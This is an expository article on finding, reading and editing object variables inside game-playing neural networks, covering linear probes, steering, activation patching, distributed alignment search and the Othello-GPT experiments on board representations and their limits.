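# Locating Controllable Object Variables Inside the World Models of Game-Playing Agents

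## Finding, editing and testing an object variable: the basic ideas

An *object variable* is a part of a neural network's internal activity that stands for one property of one thing in a game, such as what occupies square E6 or where the ball is. In a network that plays a board game, a researcher can try to find the numbers that stand for one piece, change them, and see whether the network plays as if the piece had changed. Some object variables are state variables, which describe the game as it is now, and others are plan variables, which describe what the agent is going to do with a thing, such as which way it will push a box.

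Reading such variables would let us compare an agent's internal record of the game with the real position, and perhaps predict a move before the agent makes it. We could also redirect the agent without retraining it by setting these variables, for instance by changing the goal's location in a maze agent's internal representation.

### Inside a game-playing network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. A list of 512 activations is a vector, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. The vector or array that represents the game inside the network is its latent state.

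Researchers rarely find a variable in a single neuron. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a network can store more properties than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap, so that one neuron helps represent many properties. Much of the field therefore works on the hypothesis that a property corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. How far the activation vector extends along that direction gives the property's value or strength.

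Networks that learn from game records are often transformers, the architecture behind language models. The record is a sequence of tokens (moves, or parts of the notation for moves), and each token has its own vector, called the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, other layers transform what is already there, and every layer adds its result to the stream instead of replacing it. The network converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because layers add to the stream, several of them may write the same variable, so an effective edit may need changes at more than one layer, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out.

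The expected effect of an edit depends on how the network was trained. A network trained on next-move prediction learns to give high probability to the move that came next in the record, regardless of whether it helped win the game. If an experimenter then changes the network's variable for one square, the probabilities should shift towards moves that are legal or likely on the changed board. Reinforcement learning makes actions that led to more reward more probable, so an edited agent trained this way should pick an action that would lead to reward in the changed situation, such as walking straight through a spot where a box used to stand.

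Some reward-trained agents are also model-based, meaning they have a component that predicts the effects of actions, which their designers either supply or train. Model-free agents lack this component, although Li and colleagues mention model-free navigation agents that seem to have developed internal maps anyway. Some agents also plan by tree search, which means they try out sequences of moves in a model of the game and compare the resulting positions. Editing the current state of such an agent affects its chosen move only through the positions it compares.

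### Two terms with two meanings each

According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), research communities use "world model" so differently that results under one meaning can be incomparable with results under another. The two meanings that matter for games are an internal representation of the game's current state and a learned function that predicts the next state from a state and an action. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "state" and "dynamics". People who build agents usually mean the predictive function. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines the term by learned dynamics that support prediction, simulation and decisions, and in *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) a planner compares the predicted outcomes of candidate actions before the agent acts.

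Li and colleagues adopt the other reading and make it precise. They split the network into a first part that maps the input to activations Z and a second part that maps Z to the output. Z contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, maps Z onto a simplified description of the world. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room and the simplified description is the robot's state on a floor plan.

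The two readings come apart. A lookup table could predict every next board of tic-tac-toe without error, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game. A network could equally represent the board and have no means of simulating a move. So when engineers call a video-game simulator a world model, they leave open whether anything inside it corresponds to the ball. (Some designs try to settle this in advance by reserving one vector, a slot, for each object.)

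"Controllable" has a similar problem. Here an object variable is controllable if an experimenter can set it to a chosen value and behaviour changes as expected for that value. Work on agents and simulators often uses the word for things that the agent's or player's own actions move. The survey *World Models* uses it this way when it describes Genie, a system that learns "action-controllable" virtual worlds from unlabelled internet video. In a game with a bat and a ball, the player moves only the bat. An experimenter with access to the network's activations might be able to set the bat, the ball, both or neither, and the rules of the game do not determine which.

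### Four questions of rising strength

1. Can the variable be read from the activations?
2. Does an edit to the activations change the output?
3. Does the output change in the way that the new value predicts?
4. Does the network's planning depend on the variable?

Suppose an experimenter tries to delete a knight on f3 from a chess network's internal state. Reading the knight means finding a simple function of the activations that indicates its presence. If the move probabilities shift after the edit, the activations matter somehow, but random noise might also have shifted them. The predicted change is far more specific. The knight's own moves should vanish, moves it had blocked should appear, and play on the other side of the board should stay roughly the same. It is harder to show that planning depends on the variable, which requires that the network use it to choose later moves and choose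 worse ones without it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims using a similar ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (A goes with B), intervention (changing A changes B) and counterfactuals (in this particular case, changing A would have changed B). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Of the 186 claims they reviewed in 50 papers on model internals, roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

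The warning about sufficiency applies most directly to planning. If an edit changes the agent's move, it shows that changing the edited part is enough to change the move. But the network may not need that part, because another component may carry the same information or take over when the first one fails. To show that the network depends on the variable, an experimenter therefore has to remove it as well as insert a new value.

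### Reading and editing

The usual instrument for reading is a probe, a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains on a network's activations while leaving the network itself alone. Let h be the activation vector at some layer. For a square that can be empty, black or white, a linear probe computes

softmax(Wh),

where W is a matrix with three rows, one for each possible content. The inner product of a row with h gives that content's score. The researcher fits W on positions whose contents are already known and counts how often the likeliest answer is right on fresh ones. For a quantity such as the height of a ball, a linear regressor w·h + b does the same job. Probes have to be simple. A powerful one could work out the board from the moves by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

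An edit is a deliberate change to the activations during a run, with the input left as it was. The plainest kind adds a multiple of one direction:

h′ = h + αw.

Here w might be the probe's row for "black", or that row minus the row for "white", and α sets the strength of the edit. Researchers who work on language models call this operation steering. The edit changes the probe's reading at the edited layer by construction, since it raises the score w·h by α times the squared length of w. A changed reading there is therefore not evidence that the edit worked, and the experimenter has to check what the network does afterwards.

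Activation patching takes the new value from another run instead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure with a language model. Run it on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component. Then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but put the stored activations in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" where it would have answered "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. In a game, the two inputs would be positions that differ in a single piece. Writing s for the stored vector, a full patch sets h′ = s. A patch along one direction v of length one replaces only that part of the activity:

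h′ = h + (v·s − v·h)v.

The patch still needs a direction. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, learns one. It rotates the activations with a matrix R, swaps some of the rotated coordinates for those of the stored run, and rotates back:

h′ = R⁻¹((I − D)Rh + DRs),

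where I is the identity matrix and D picks out the coordinates to swap. The researcher writes down a simple program that the network might be following, works out what the program would answer with one of its variables swapped, and trains R until the patched network gives that answer as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. The share of patches that produce the right answer on new examples is the interchange intervention accuracy.

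A small example from the same paper shows why the rotation matters. A network with two hidden numbers computes "p and q". It rotates the input (p, q) by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers and subtracts 1.8. A positive total means "true". We run it on (0, 1) and patch in the first hidden number from a run on (1, 1). If that number stood for p, the answer should now be "true". Instead, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false", because p is spread over both hidden numbers. If we undo the rotation before the patch and redo it afterwards, the total is 0.08 and the answer is "true", as it should be.

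### A two-number example

A probe can recover a variable exactly from activations that have no effect on the network's output. For example, let the hidden state be h = (x, x), two copies of one number, and let the output be y = h₂. A probe that reads h₁ recovers x exactly, but adding 5 to h₁ leaves y unchanged because nothing downstream depends on h₁. Adding 5 to h₂ raises y by 5. Li and colleagues describe the general case, in which one part of the activations contains a perfectly good world model (in the sense of a state representation), but the rest of the network depends only on the other part.

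In the same example, an edit can also move the output in the wrong direction. Any probe with weights (a, 1 − a) is perfect, since ax + (1 − a)x = x. With a = 2, the probe computes 2h₁ − h₂, and an edit along its weights adds (2, −1) to h. This raises the probe's reading by 5 but lowers the output by 1. A probe fitted with a penalty on large weights would have a = ½, and an edit along (½, ½) happens to work. This is luck, because the penalty takes no account of what the output depends on.

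### Controls

Several comparisons are needed before a probe score or an edit means much.

- *An untrained network.* Random layers can preserve a good deal of their input, so a probe may succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Li and colleagues suggest putting a random function in place of the network's first part and training the same sort of probe on that, which gives the score a floor. They also ask whether an equally simple function of the raw input would do. This matters a lot for video games, where the ball is already visible in the picture.
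- *Shuffled labels.* If a probe can also fit labels that the researcher has assigned at random, its accuracy on the true ones partly reflects its own capacity to memorise.
- *Random directions of equal size.* Any sufficiently hard push disturbs the output, so the chosen direction has to beat arbitrary ones of the same length. The margin can be modest. In four language models, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how sensitive the output is to a small step along a direction. Probe directions scored 37.6% above random ones. Directions from a simpler recipe, the difference between average activations with and without a concept, scored 90.4% above random.
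- *Side effects.* After the edit, the researcher should read the other variables again and check the rest of the output. An edit that removes a pawn and scrambles half the board has not set one variable.
- *The unedited baseline.* This is the score that the untouched network gets when judged against the edited situation. Two boards that differ by one piece share most of their legal moves, so the baseline may already be high.

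### What a working edit leaves open

Even if an edit passes all of these tests, the edited direction may not be the network's own variable, and several papers from 2026 give reasons for caution. Joshi and colleagues call a direction that reliably shifts behaviour a control handle. Such a handle may mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the network's ordinary computation does not take. To call it the network's variable, one would want it to carry over to new kinds of input and to combine properly with the rest of the computation.

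Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument for the same conclusion. A small edit changes the output by approximately αJv, where v is the steering direction, α is the strength of the edit, and the matrix J records how the output responds to each activation. If J sends some direction v₀ to zero, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the effect unchanged. Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same effect, and behaviour alone cannot single out one of them.

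Their experiments are less decisive than the algebra. In two language models, adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made almost no difference to traits such as politeness, with average effect sizes of 0.119 and 0.131, where 0.2 counts as negligible. We would expect roughly this result if most directions do nothing. In another test, two steering vectors for sentiment pointed partly in opposite directions (cosine −0.54) and still gave nearly the same scores. This could mean that very different vectors can have the same effect, or that neither vector had much effect.

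Learned probes have a related weakness, which Shafran and Geva measured in four models. The output responds mainly to a small set of directions, equivalent to about 1% of the available dimensions, and the set changes with the context. Ordinary probes also pick up directions outside this set, which help to predict the label but hardly affect the output. When Shafran and Geva confined their probes to the directions that the output responds to, median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. The most accurate probe is therefore not necessarily the best one for editing. Because the effective directions vary so much between contexts, one failed edit at one position is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use a variable.

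An older result is more troubling because it concerns edits that have exactly the effect the experimenter predicted. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can succeed by activating a *dormant pathway*, a route to the output that carries no signal in normal operation. Their toy network extends the two-number example. The hidden state is h = (x, 0, x) and the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but always zero, so only the third normally affects the output. Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between the first two coordinate axes. The patching formula gives h′ = (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the patch had replaced x. Yet h₃, which normally carries x to the output, is still 1. The patch used the difference in h₁ between the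 two runs to change h₂, and that changed the output.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The test sentences introduce two people, say Mary and John, and break off just as John hands something over, so the right next word is "Mary". Distributed alignment search found a direction inside one layer that cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, although patching that layer's whole activation vector did not reduce the preference. When they removed the component of the direction that cannot reach the output, the effect shrank to 13.5%. The same step reduced the effect of a direction in the residual stream only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

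Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the word "illusion" for these results. Patches along the suspect direction flipped the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also apply the removal test to h₃ in the toy network, the direction that both sides regard as genuine, and it keeps only 20% of its effect, so a genuine direction can fail the test. This objection to the test seems right, but a patch can still produce the expected output by a route that the network does not normally take.

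Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common edits, including patching, regularly push activations outside the range they occupy in normal runs. Often this is harmless, because later layers ignore the difference. To study the harmful cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, inactive on every test prompt, and then ran distributed alignment search on the models. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the search's successful edits relied mostly on the planted pathways, at least when those pathways showed up as abnormal activity in single neurons. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on such activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits on a grammar task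 did when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to be genuine. Their checks are unreliable when every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal.

The danger that an edit works through a dormant pathway is greatest when an optimiser chooses the edit and the test has only two possible answers. In a game, the rules fix which moves become legal or illegal after any change to the board, so the experimenter can test dozens of predictions by editing one square, and can repeat the test over thousands of positions. It is easy to imagine a dormant pathway that turns "he" into "she", but one that reproduced the right set of legal moves in position after position would have to behave much like the variable the experimenter was looking for.

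## Othello-GPT: reading and changing the state of a board square

The standard example of such a test is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict the next move in Othello games. The object variables are the contents of the 64 squares. The network received only sequences of moves, never a board, so it had to compute whatever it represents about the squares from the moves.

### The game

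Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more enemy discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then turns over every enemy disc trapped this way, in all directions. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins. Discs never leave the board, but a disc may change colour many times, often because of a move several squares away.

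Suppose Black is to move, C3 is empty, D3 and E3 hold white discs, and F3 holds a black one. Black may play C3 because the new disc and F3 would enclose D3 and E3. If we turn D3 black, C3 is no longer legal along this line, because the disc next to it is now black. If we turn E3 black instead, C3 stays legal, because the new disc and E3 would still enclose D3. If we remove E3, the gap makes C3 illegal, unless it is legal along another line. Flipping a disc and removing it can therefore have different effects on which moves are legal, and an edit to the network should reproduce the right ones.

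### Training on moves alone

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) gave Othello-GPT eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and activation vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can put a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). The tokens are arbitrary labels, so they don't indicate that C4 is next to B4. The researchers trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, from which it can learn which moves are legal but not which are good.

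On games outside the training set, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. C5 is one of four possible opening moves, so this excluded a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%. Some of the test boards may have come up in training, since different move orders can lead to the same position, but the test sequences had not.

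Checking only whether the top prediction is legal is a lenient test. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) generated 1,000 whole games by sampling each move from the network's predicted probabilities, and 885 of them were legal throughout. About one game in nine contained an illegal move, which is still a low error rate given that each game has about 58 moves.

Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 140,000 championship games. It predicted illegal moves more often than the version trained on random games (5.17% of its top predictions were illegal), and its internal representation of the board was harder to read. Unless noted otherwise, the results below are for networks trained on random games.

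### Why the first linear probes failed

Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer to read each square from the activation vector of the latest move, with three possible answers: black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time. Linear probes beat that, but their error rate never fell below 20.4%, and on an untrained network it was already as low as 26.7%. They then tried probes with one intermediate layer,

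softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)),

where x is the activation vector and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The error of these nonlinear probes was 11.3% after the network's first layer and 1.7% after the seventh. On an untrained network it stayed above 25%. Training had evidently put the board into the activations, but apparently in a form that a weighted sum could not recover.

The nonlinear probes, however, might have computed the colours from simpler variables. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, March 2023) identified these variables. The clue was a neuron that responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black one on E2 when the move number was odd, and to the reverse colours when it was even. Nanda trained separate linear probes on odd and even moves. Both predicted the colours with nearly perfect accuracy, and their directions were almost exact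 opposites. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white.

Following one disc over two turns shows why a linear probe fails in this case. Let m be the coordinate for square F5, with the value +1 if the disc there belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose F5 holds a black disc and Black is to move, so m = +1. After Black plays elsewhere, White is to move and m = −1, although the disc is still black. If the disc were white and Black's move didn't flip it, m would change from −1 to +1, so we can't infer the disc's colour from m alone.

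Adding the player's identity does not rescue the linear probe. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. F5 is black when (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Suppose a linear score am + bt + c is positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding them gives c > 0. The two white cases give c < 0 in the same way, which is a contradiction. With one intermediate layer the problem disappears, since

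ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t)

equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes had learned something of this sort. The other ingredient is certainly available: Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, read whose turn it was from the activations with a linear probe that was more than 99% accurate.

The explanation also accounts for the size of the original error. Whether a square is empty does not depend on whose turn it is, so a linear probe can identify the empty squares. If its colour predictions are no better than chance on the occupied squares, which make up 47% of the board, it will be wrong on about 23.5% of the board, close to the linear probes' actual error rate.

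Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled every square as mine, yours or empty and trained one linear probe per layer on all moves. Accuracy rose from 90.9% in the first layer to 99.6% near the end of the network. Linear probes for black and white had stopped at 75%, and even the nonlinear ones reached only 98.7%. (Their score for an untrained network, about 35%, is a poor floor, because always answering "empty" does better than that.)

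Other groups obtained the same result with networks they trained themselves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, measured about 75% accuracy when squares were labelled black or white, and up to 99.5% when they were labelled mine or yours. Nanda and colleagues took Black to be the mover at every odd move, but a forced pass shifts the alternation by one. Baldwin and Cao and colleagues therefore took the mover from the game itself.

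Nanda and colleagues also traced how the network detects empty squares. A square is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared in the game record, so the network only needs to collect the earlier tokens, which attention heads in the first layer do. The vector they write for a played square points nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine of −0.862. A probe's accuracy at telling empty from occupied squares rises from 76.8% before this attention step to 98.9% after it. Some heads attend only to the mover's own earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the network's coding of pieces as "mine" or "yours".

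### Two ways to turn over a disc

The original edit uses the nonlinear probe as a guide. To turn E6 from white to black, Li and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. They ran the network on a partial game up to a chosen layer and took the activation vector x of the latest move.
2. They wrote down the target board B′, identical to the board that the probe read except for a black disc on E6.
3. They computed the probe's loss L on B′, which is large when the probe gives the target board a low probability, and moved x a small step in the direction that reduces it: x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x. They repeated this step several times, so that the probe came to read black on E6.
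4. They put the new vector in place of the old one, ran the next layer, and edited its output in the same way. After the last layer they read off the move probabilities.

The procedure reduces the same kind of loss as probe training, but it changes the activations while keeping the probe's weights fixed. It does not prevent side effects on the other 63 squares, so Li and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for them, which brought no clear improvement.

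Linear directions allow the simpler, additive edit from the previous section. Nanda and colleagues added the probe vector for the square's desired content at every layer. They added the square's "mine" vector to turn an opponent's disc into one belonging to the player about to move, and its "empty" vector to erase a disc.

The two methods make similar edits when the probe is linear. A gradient step then adds α(w_new − Σ p_c w_c), where w_new is the vector for the new content, w_c is the vector for content c, and p_c is the probability the probe gives c. If the probe is almost certain of the old content, the sum is almost equal to w_old, so the first step adds approximately α(w_new − w_old). The additive edit uses only the w_new term. With a nonlinear probe, the direction of the step depends on x, so the same flip may require a different edit in every position.

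### Counting the errors

A good edit should change the whole set of predicted moves, so Li and colleagues evaluated more than the top prediction. They took the N moves to which the network gave the highest probability, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and compared them with the legal moves. Each legal move missing from the network's list counts as an error (a false negative), as does each illegal move on the list (a false positive).

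The list of legal moves and the list of the network's top predictions have the same length, so errors come in pairs. If eight moves are legal and the network's top eight include only seven of them, the missing legal move and the illegal move in its place count as two errors. Errors for the unedited baseline are counted the same way.

The first two rows below come from Li and colleagues, with 1,000 test cases each, and the other four from Nanda and colleagues.

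| Edit | Unedited baseline | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip by gradient descent, boards reachable in legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip by gradient descent, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Adding a vector, late positions only | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Undo the latest turning-over of a disc | 1.69 | 0.49 |

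An average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases is about 60 misplaced moves, so the network's list of moves was exactly right in at least 94% of cases. If the push had merely disturbed the network, the error count would have risen instead of falling close to zero. The network also applied the rules at least as well to unreachable boards as to reachable ones, though it cannot have learned the continuations of unreachable boards from its training data, because no legal game leads to them.

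Erasing a disc is a hard test for a different reason. The record still contains the move that put the disc there, and in Othello no square receives a second disc. A network that ruled out every token already on the record would never predict the erased square, even where the edited board allows a move there. The average was 0.02 errors, so at least 99% of the lists were exactly right. The network therefore probably doesn't follow such a rule, unless the erased square was hardly ever a legal move. Gradient descent averaged 0.11 errors on the same task.

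Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. The last row of the table gives the result of subtracting the "flipped" direction for such a disc, which should restore its earlier colour. This reduced the error count, but by much less than the direct edits did.

The count ignores how probable the moves on the list are, so it can hide weak edits. In Nanda's first trials, which changed a single coordinate after one layer, newly legal moves tended to get less probability than moves that had been legal all along. Illegal moves in these games usually had a log probability around −11 and legal ones around −2. An edit that raises a move from −11 to −4 has clearly worked, but the network still ranks the move below the other legal ones. Li and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a measure that compares the full probability distribution with a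 uniform one over the legal moves, and found the same overall trend.

They also used flips to find out which discs a prediction depends on, flipping each disc in turn and recording how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, almost the only discs that mattered were the ones that made the move legal. Where a move would trap several discs in a row, only the first had an effect. This follows from the rules, as the example of D3 and E3 shows. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned something about which moves are good.

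Editing one square sometimes changes another. Baldwin flipped a disc on A1, which should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network then gave B4 too little probability. The probe showed that B2 had also changed colour, because the directions for A1 and B2 are not perpendicular. It is unclear whether the network itself mixes the two squares or the probe had picked up a correlation between them. In either case, the network's predictions were right for the board it now represented, with both discs flipped.

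*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) showed that the additive edit also works in networks trained on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Vectors from a probe for the ordinary game edited the variant's board nearly as well as vectors from the variant's own probe, even though the cosine similarity between the two sets was only about 0.67. Such networks seem to use one representation of the board for both games. The result also illustrates a warning from the previous section that a successful edit does not prove the network itself uses that exact direction.

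### Later layers restore the old value

In one example, Li and colleagues edited the activations after the fifth layer to flip the disc on C4, and the probe then decoded the new colour. One layer later, it decoded the old colour again. They repeated the edit at that layer and the ones after it, and the change persisted. This is why both methods above edit several layers. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing five layers, starting at the fourth.

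Attention is the most likely cause of the restoration. The edit changes only the vector of the latest move. The vectors of all earlier moves still carry information about the real game, and attention in every later layer can copy some of it into the edited vector. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* gives this explanation and adds that an edit at one layer still has an effect in the right direction, though a weaker one. Nanda and colleagues also found that the edit worked only when they applied it to enough layers. They suggest that later layers may also use information that earlier layers had already added to the residual stream, or that the network may repair its own computations after a disturbance, as some language models do.

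A second copy of the board in the same vector could be another source, but there is some evidence against it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed a square's probe directions from the activations at one layer and trained a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate of random guessing among three answers. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, but not a nonlinear copy or information in the vectors of earlier moves.

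Edits work best in the middle layers. In earlier layers, the network's representation of the board is still unreliable, and later layers have many chances to overwrite a change. Near the end, too few layers remain to turn a changed board into changed moves. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and succeeded mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Their edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predictions, even though their probes were near their most accurate there. The difference between what a probe can read and what the network uses was even clearer in a one-layer network. It played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it, but edits to that board did not carry over to its moves.

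A single edit can be enough if its strength is well chosen. Baldwin flipped two discs at once after layer 4 and obtained nearly the right distribution of moves. Baldwin also replaced the entire activation vector with one representing the board from a different game. Baldwin computed the new vector by multiplying the desired probe readings by the pseudo-inverse of the linear probe's matrix. Over roughly 28,000 such replacements, the predictions fitted the new board best when the vector was replaced after layer 4 or 5. When it was replaced too early, the representation mostly reverted to the true board.

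An experimenter can set these variables but usually has to keep the rest of the computation from changing them back, because the record of moves is unchanged and still implies the original disc. The edits also work late in the game, as the table shows. By then, however, the legal moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether the network relies on a single model of the board.

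### One vector for the square, one for its content

A set of linear probes for Othello-GPT contains 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each possible state of each square (A1 mine, A1 yours, A1 empty, and so on). The set doesn't encode that "E6 mine" and "E6 empty" share a square, or that "E6 mine" and "F2 mine" share a property. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe with these connections built in. It follows a scheme that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for representing structured information in neural networks.

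The probe has a vector r_s for each square s and a vector f_c for each possible content c, which Lee and colleagues call a colour even when the square is empty. In their main version, square vectors have 52 numbers and colour vectors have two. A learned linear map M converts the network's activation vector h into a binding matrix B with 52 rows and two columns. The score for content c on square s is

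r_sᵀBf_c,

and the probe's answer for the square is the colour with the highest score.

To see how one matrix can hold a whole board, write y(s) for the content of square s and build B as a sum of 64 terms:

B = Σ r_s f_y(s)ᵀ.

Each term is an outer product, a 52×2 table that contains every number in the square vector multiplied by every number in the colour vector. If all square vectors had length one and were perpendicular to each other, multiplying B by r_sᵀ would remove every term except the one for square s and leave f_y(s)ᵀ, the colour vector of whatever is there. The product of that vector with f_c is highest for the matching colour if the three colour vectors point in sufficiently different directions. But 64 vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 52 dimensions, so other squares add a little noise to the reading.

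Changing one square means swapping one outer product. To turn square s from an old colour into a new one, we change the matrix by

ΔB = r_s(f_new − f_old)ᵀ.

The score for colour c on any square u then changes by (r_uᵀr_s)(f_new − f_old)ᵀf_c. This change favours the new colour on square s and is zero for squares whose vectors are perpendicular to r_s, so those squares keep their contents. Lee and colleagues used the pseudo-inverse of M to convert ΔB into a change in the network's activations, rescaled it and added it to h at every layer. To change several squares, they summed the ΔB matrices first.

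In a test on 1,000 positions, where a move counted as predicted if its probability exceeded 1%, the error count was close to zero, even for combinations of several edits. This is a best case, because a range of edit strengths was tried on every position. Ordinary probe vectors did equally well under the same conditions and combined just as easily. The tensor-product probe therefore offers no gain in control, but it does give a more compact description of what an experimenter controls.

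The probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes, and both are about 99% accurate. Cao and colleagues fitted the two kinds independently and obtained 99.20% and 99.37%. The 192 linear directions can also be approximated from the smaller probe's parameters. To test whether any compression would have done as well, Lee and colleagues reduced the linear probes to a similar number of parameters with a standard method, truncated singular value decomposition, and accuracy fell to 85%. The comparison somewhat favours their own probe, because they trained it under its constraint but compressed the linear probes after training.

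Better evidence comes from the square vectors, because the probe's training data did not specify which squares are neighbours. About 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belong to squares that touch it on the board, and most of the others belong to squares on the same row, column or diagonal. To check whether the probe would impose this pattern on any data, Lee and colleagues trained it on artificial activations, in which each combination of square and colour had its own random vector. Distances between squares on the board explained 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors for Othello-GPT, but only 24% for the artificial data. Some of the pattern therefore comes from the statistics of Othello boards and the form of the probe, and the rest from the network.

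This fits the idea of an object with a property better than a list of directions does. "Mine" is the same vector on every square, a square keeps its identity when its content changes, and one formula gives the edit for any square and any change of content. However, a researcher has to know in advance that the world consists of squares and colours, whereas sparse autoencoders look for directions without such labels.

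Lee and colleagues' probe multiplies square vectors by colour vectors, but they do not claim that Othello-GPT does the same. With 64 numbers per square vector instead of 52, the probe only rewrites the 192 directions in another form. Its parts are also not unique, because a matching change to M can cancel a change to the colour vectors. When Cao and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, an angle between colour vectors was 131.3° in one run and 104.5° in another, with the same accuracy. The scores are a safer guide to the network than the geometry of the vectors used to compute them. To check the scores, Cao and colleagues compared pairs of legal moves from the same position, where one move turned over a particular disc and the other did not. The gap between the "mine" and "yours" scores for that disc differed by about 14 between the two moves, enough to change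 the probe's answer from near certainty of one owner to near certainty of the other.

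## Othello-GPT: whether the edits show a single model of the board

Othello-GPT's predictions closely follow edits to its internal board, so the variables for the squares affect its moves. This does not show that the network has a single model of the board on which everything else it does depends. The network might also have shortcuts for working out the legal moves from the record of moves without using the board, or it might use the board only for the task it was trained on. There is also an older doubt about how much a probe score means.

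### How much of a probe's score comes free

A probe that reads the board with 75% accuracy sounds informative until we ask how well a classifier could guess the board without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score obtainable from a restricted description of the input, which the researcher declares in advance. The ceiling is the best score obtainable from the whole input. The normalised score is

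U = (probe − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

If U is 0, the probe does no better than the restricted description, and if U is 1, it recovers everything the input determines. For a numerical target T, such as the height of a ball, the scores are shares of variance explained. The floor is 1 − E[Var(T | O)]/Var(T), where O is the restricted description, and the ceiling has the same form with the full input in place of O. For Othello, Garg uses accuracy instead, and the ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board.

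The accuracy floor depends on what the description contains. Garg tried three descriptions, none of which involves flipping discs. The move number and the position of the square give 62% accuracy. Adding information about the last few moves raises this to 66%, and adding which player put a disc on the square and how long ago raises it to about 80%. This last description amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour, so computing the flips accounts for the gap between 80% and 100%.

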